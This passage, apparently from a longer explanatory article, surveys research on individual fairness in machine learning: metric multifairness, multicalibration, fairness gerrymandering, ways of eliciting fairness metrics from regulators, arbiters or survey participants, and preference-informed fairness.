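The algorithm can also correct the predictions of a trained model. Suppose a bank has predictions for N applicants. The algorithm treats each prediction as a separate unknown and finds the N numbers that satisfy metric multifairness and stay as close as possible to the originals, measured for example by squared difference. This requires scored pairs but not the model's training data. The correction covers only those N people, because it does not produce a formula for new applicants. Kim and colleagues suggest that an advertising platform could use this method to block discriminatory targeting, such as the steakhouse's, without relying on the advertisers.

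An outsider can also use a comparison to prove that a predictor is unfair. For one comparison chosen in advance, with β = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, this takes on the order of 6,000 scored pairs at 95% confidence, ignoring constant factors. This is useful for yes/no decisions, where the outsider sees only one outcome per person. Two similar people with the same probability of a yes can get different answers by chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for a consistent difference across thousands of pairs.

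### How it compares with other standards

Approximate metric-fairness limits the share of unfair pairs without requiring a list of groups, while metric multifairness protects only the comparisons in C. Each can rule out unfair predictors that the other allows. For example, the predictor that gave every member of a 5% group a probability of 0 and their outside counterparts 0.8 satisfies approximate metric-fairness with α = 0.01. It violates metric multifairness if C contains the comparison between these two sets of people and the sampling gives that comparison enough weight. In the example with random halves, a predictor that treats 25% of pairs unfairly satisfies metric multifairness but violates approximate metric-fairness for any α below 0.25.

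Rothblum and Yona assume a fully known metric, but their linear learner could run with exact distances for only the disjoint pairs in the training sample. Their approach and Kim and colleagues' therefore differ less in the number of distances they use than their assumptions suggest. The clearer advantage of Kim and colleagues' method is that it works with noisy distances.

Metric multifairness grew out of multicalibration, which does not need a metric. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues defined multicalibration for predicted probabilities in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Among the members of a group who get a prediction of 70%, for example, the event should happen to about 70%. The same must hold for every prediction value and every group in a large collection. They proved that any model can be adjusted to meet this standard with almost no loss of accuracy.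 No such guarantee is possible for metric multifairness, because a metric may require similar treatment for people whose outcomes differ.

Multicalibration, on the other hand, judges predictions against the outcomes in the data. If past discrimination has lowered a group's incomes, and therefore its loan repayments, a multicalibrated predictor will reflect this. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their standard does not address unfair data. A metric can correct for such unfairness by treating people as more similar than they appear from their repayment records.

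Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, also protect a large collection of groups, but they require roughly equal approval rates or equal false positive rates. In their example, a classifier approves only black men and white women, so it approves half of each race and half of each gender but no black women. Checking all such subgroups reveals the problem without a metric. But equal approval rates ignore differences in qualifications, and equal false positive rates rely on recorded outcomes.

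Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is as hard as agnostic learning, which can be intractable even for simple classes of groups. In practice, they used ordinary regression as a substitute. On a data set about communities and crime, they learned classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of groups based on 18 protected attributes. This is encouraging for metric multifairness, which could use the same kind of shortcut, but the evidence is indirect, and Kim and colleagues' own results are purely theoretical.

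Later papers discuss metric multifairness mainly in relation to other standards. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) lists it beside approximate metric-fairness as a way to protect subgroups, and *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) describes it as "average metric fairness" over predefined groups. Jung and colleagues make a similar point more critically, calling it "a statistical rather than individual notion of fairness". They also note that it depends on numerical distances, whereas their own method requires people only to judge whether two individuals should be treated similarly.

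## Where a fairness metric could come from

Both 2018 papers assume that someone outside the learning program supplies the distances. Rothblum and Yona suggest that a regulator could specify the metric, and they note that credit scores and insurance risk scores already provide one in some fields. In other fields, they write, relying on a metric is "clearly a limitation". They propose that machine learning might recover a metric from data with fair labels, though someone would first have to decide which labels are fair.

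Kim and colleagues doubt that an existing score is always good enough. Credit scores, for example, may encode past discrimination even though comparing them looks objective, and a metric based on them would then permit more of it. The researchers expect a better metric to need input from sociologists, legal scholars and specialists in the field, so their method relies on an expert panel.

They also suggest mixing two metrics. One could follow credit scores, which tend to predict repayment accurately, while the other corrects for disadvantage by requiring similar treatment for the top percentiles of each group. For example, suppose the corrective distance is the difference between two people's percentile ranks within their own groups, and the mixed distance is the average of the credit and corrective distances. A majority applicant with a score of 0.8 and a minority applicant with a score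 of 0.5 are both at the 90th percentile of their groups. Their credit distance is 0.3 and their corrective distance is 0, so their mixed distance is 0.15. Mixing the metrics therefore halves the largest gap the lender may leave between their chances of a loan.

The mixture also moves some people further apart. Suppose another majority applicant has a score of 0.5, which is the 40th percentile of the majority. A metric based on credit scores alone would require the same chance for this person and the minority applicant. Under the mixture they are 0.25 apart, so the lender can favour the minority applicant by up to 25 percentage points. However, distances have no direction, so the lender could instead favour the majority applicant by the same amount.

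Another option is to base the metric on the quality the program is trying to predict. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues did this in 2016, in effect putting any two people who would repay a loan at distance 0 from each other. Gillen, Jung and colleagues point out in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018) that fairness can then never conflict with predicted merit. But a college may want to favour applicants from a group that has suffered discrimination even if it expects them to get lower grades. It may also want to count only differences that people can change.

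### Learning from reports of unfair treatment

Gillen and colleagues instead imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot quantify it. In each round, a lender sees several new applicants, gives each a probability of being chosen, picks one and observes the result. The regulator then identifies every pair whose probabilities differed by more than the distance between the two applicants under the unstated fairness metric, without saying by how much.

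These reports still contain numerical information. If the regulator objects to a gap of 0.3 between two applicants, their distance is below 0.3. If the regulator doesn't object, it is at least 0.3. Over many rounds, the program can narrow down the metric because Gillen and colleagues assume that it has a simple form, called a Mahalanobis metric:

d(x, x′) = ‖Ax − Ax′‖.

One possible metric uses a fixed matrix A to rescale and mix the recorded features, then takes the ordinary straight-line distance between two people's results. If A multiplies age by 0, two people who differ only in age are at distance 0. With 10 features, just 55 numbers determine every distance.

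Over T rounds, the number of rounds with violations larger than 1/T grows only as the logarithm of T. The lender's total excess loss over the best fair policy grows roughly as the square root of T, so running the program for 100 times as many rounds cuts the average excess loss per round to about a tenth.

The regulator must report every violation of an exact metric, which means checking 190 pairs in each round of 20 applicants. The regulator also has to see the probabilities, not only the decisions. The program learns by treating real applicants unfairly. The guarantee compares only applicants in the same round, so two identical people who apply a week apart can get different chances. Gillen and colleagues note that if the guarantee also compared applicants across rounds, no program could always keep both the violations and the average loss low.

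Kim and colleagues consider the Mahalanobis assumption strong, and *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) drops it. Its method still relies on an auditor who spots violations, but it works for a broad class of similarity functions, including some that are not metrics in the mathematical sense.

### Asking who is closer to whom

A program can also collect judgements before it makes any decisions. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes questioning a "human fairness arbiter", a person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. Some questions are fairly easy, such as whether applicant a is more like b or c. Giving the distance between two applicants as a number is much harder, so the method requires this as rarely as possible.

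The method relies on the fact that underestimating distances is safe. A predictor that stays within limits that are too tight also stays within the true ones. Pick one applicant, r, as a reference point. For any two others, x and y, the triangle inequality gives

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y),

so the left-hand side never overestimates their distance.

With 1,000 applicants, the arbiter first answers about 9,000 easy questions, which lets the program sort the others by their distance from r. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for the first and last applicants on the list. If these differ by more than 0.1, the program splits the list in half and repeats this for each half. This takes at most about 140 numerical answers, compared with 499,500 for all pairs. But at ten seconds per question, the sorting alone would take the arbiter 25 hours.

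A single reference point can also greatly underestimate a distance. If x and y are both 0.4 from r, the estimate of their distance is 0, although the true distance could be as high as 0.8. The predictor must then treat them identically, which is fair but may reduce accuracy. Ilvento therefore uses several reference points and takes the largest estimate for each pair.

Extending the metric to new applicants also requires assuming that a program can learn, from the recorded features, whether somebody is within a given distance of a reference point. If arbiters agree with one another but no program can learn their judgements, Ilvento suggests that the decision may always need human oversight.

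The main results assume that there is one arbiter, or several who always agree, and that their answers are consistent and do not change. A relaxed version allows some noise and lets arbiters say that a comparison is too close to call. When arbiters differ slightly on a distance, Ilvento suggests using the smallest one, which respects every arbiter's limit. Strong disagreements call for discussion and may show that society has no shared view of who is similar. Ilvento leaves open who should choose the arbiters, including whether historically disadvantaged groups should pick some of them.

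*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) described the literature on learning such metrics as scarce and named Ilvento's paper as the most relevant. The 2026 experiments by Olson and colleagues, which used the same kind of easy question, are encouraging. But they compared the estimated metric with a known true one, which a lender or regulator would not have.

### Asking only who should be treated alike

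Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, doubt that experts can judge how similar two people are. They ask only which pairs are equally deserving, and record the answers as links in a "fairness graph". They expect the links to be subjective, noisy and incomplete, and need them for only a small sample of the people in the training data.

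Jung and colleagues give people four possible answers about a pair: A and B should be treated alike, A should be treated at least as well as B, B should be treated at least as well as A, or there is no constraint. A metric cannot express the one-sided answers. For example, a person who thinks the police watch minorities more closely could require that a minority defendant be treated at least as well as a white defendant with the same record. The answers do not have to be consistent, and the program gives more weight to constraints that more people support.

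Jung and colleagues used a simpler question in their experiments on the COMPAS data. Each of the 43 participants, all undergraduates at one university, saw 50 random pairs of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and said whether the two should get equal predictions of reoffending. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and type of charge, but not whether the person had reoffended. The researchers gave them no guidance on what fairness means. The students produced 1,432 constraints, or about 33 each.

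Jung and colleagues then trained models on each student's constraints separately. Without any constraints, the model was wrong about 32% of defendants, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some students' constraints allowed much fairer predictions with only a small loss of accuracy, while others allowed nothing better than a mixture of the most accurate model and random guessing.

The number of constraints explained only part of this variation. With a slack of 0.3, its correlation with the error rate was about 0.69, but among students who chose about 16 constraints, error rates still varied by nearly 8 percentage points. Even students at the same university had very different ideas of fairness, which is a problem for any method that assumes all the judges agree.

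When Jung and colleagues pooled all the constraints, they could keep the best possible accuracy while violating the constraints by about 25% on average. They take this as evidence that a small fraction of the constraints, roughly a quarter, caused the difficulty, but smaller violations spread over more pairs would give the same average. They call their findings preliminary and note that the students were not people affected by the predictions. They measured the results only on the training data.

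### Judging whole decision rules

Rothblum explored a different source of judgements with Cynthia Dwork, Christina Ilvento and Pragya Sur in *Abstracting Fairness* (2020). They were inspired by counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 and which requires that a person's outcome be the same as it would have been if their race, or another protected attribute, had been different. Checking this takes a causal model of how race affects things like income and address, and a contrived model can make a blatantly unfair rule pass. Rothblum and his coauthors therefore imagined an expert who looks at a rule together with its causal model and accepts or rejects the combination.

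They show that a program can extract a rough metric from these verdicts. Every yes/no rule that the expert accepts implies a metric that puts two people at distance 0 if they get the same decision and at distance 1 if they don't. The program could get finer distances by combining verdicts from experts with different tolerances for unfairness.

The basic procedure tries every possible rule, so it is only a proof of principle. With thirty people, there are over a billion possible yes/no rules, and the procedure may have to try each one with many causal models. The procedure may also find several metrics. Suppose the expert accepts one rule that approves applicants A and B but not C, and another that approves only A. Then A and B are at distance 0 under the first rule and distance 1 under the second. The methods of the 2018 papers need a single metric, so somebody would still have to choose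 one.

An expert may also know who should be treated alike without knowing who should be approved. Such an expert cannot tell a rule from its exact opposite, because both group the same people together. A program can then recover only which people belong together, but that is enough for a rough metric.

The result also applies to making models easier to understand so that people can reject unfair ones. Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues point out that anyone who can reliably tell fair rules from unfair ones already has the information needed for a rough metric. Human inspection therefore still needs a standard of similarity, although people may not have to write it down.

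### Does a metric assume the moral answer?

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher objects that a metric presupposes the moral judgements it is supposed to supply. To decide how similar two loan applicants are, we must already know which differences should count. Suppose one applicant earns less because employers discriminated against her. A metric that includes income lets the lender treat her worse than a better-paid applicant, while a metric that corrects for the discrimination might not. The requirement to treat similar people similarly doesn't determine which metric is right, because the lender can satisfy it under either one.

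The 2018 papers largely accept this premise. Rothblum and Yona describe the metric as a way to specify social norms, and Kim and colleagues expect its designers to address legal and ethical concerns separately from the learning task. On this view, individual fairness enforces a moral judgement that somebody else has made. Fleisher's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that individual fairness defines fairness than against its use as a constraint on lenders.

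Ilvento's approach offers a partial reply, because it treats fairness as something people can recognize without being able to describe. An arbiter can judge two applicants alike without a theory of which differences matter, and people may agree more easily on specific cases than on principles. But an arbiter's hidden biases can end up in the metric. To detect them, Ilvento suggests asking the arbiter whether race, for example, should affect a particular judgement. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters could judge the same pair with race removed or changed. Ilvento concedes that this is not a complete solution. The method also cannot choose the arbiters, and much of the moral judgement moves to that choice.

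Even a good metric does not rule out treating everybody badly. Jung and colleagues recall a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser after the 1960s campus protests at Columbia University, that the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else. Similarly, a lender that rejects every applicant satisfies perfect metric-fairness.

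The condition also never requires different treatment for different people. Ilvento gives the example of a tax system that treats the richest and the poorest alike but the middle class differently. Most people would call this unfair, yet it can satisfy the condition. Requiring different treatment is difficult for yes/no decisions, because at least two of any three people must get the same answer, even if all three are equally far apart.

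### When similar people want different things

Suppose two equally qualified people use a job site, and one wants to work in engineering and the other in nursing. If they are at distance 0, perfect metric-fairness requires the site to show them the same mix of advertisements, even though they would prefer different mixes. In *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019), Kim, Rothblum, Yona and Aleksandra Korolova addressed this problem by allowing departures from individual fairness that match people's own preferences.

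Their condition compares each person with every other person. A comparison passes if the first person's treatment is fair relative to the second's, or if the first person likes their own treatment at least as much as some alternative that would have been fair.

For example, suppose two people are at distance 0.2, and the second sees 80% engineering advertisements and 20% nursing advertisements. A fair mix for the first would contain at least 60% engineering advertisements, and so at most 40% nursing. If the first person prefers nursing, the site can show them 90% nursing advertisements, because they like this better than any fair mix. If the first person prefers engineering, the site can't show them that mix, because they would prefer any fair one.

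The change makes no difference when everybody wants the same result, as loan applicants usually do, because the worse-treated person then always prefers the fair alternatives. It matters more when people rank several outcomes differently. *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings* (2021) applies the changed condition to the assignment of doctors. Two doctors at distance 0 must either have the same chances of each outcome or each prefer their own chances to the other's.

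Giving everyone their favourite outcome always satisfies the condition, and *Preference-Informed Fairness* presents this as an advantage. Giving everyone their favourite is feasible for advertisements, but often impossible for scarce jobs or hospital posts. The job site would still need a metric, and would also have to find out what people want. If it inferred this from past clicks, people who had rarely seen engineering advertisements might wrongly appear uninterested in them.
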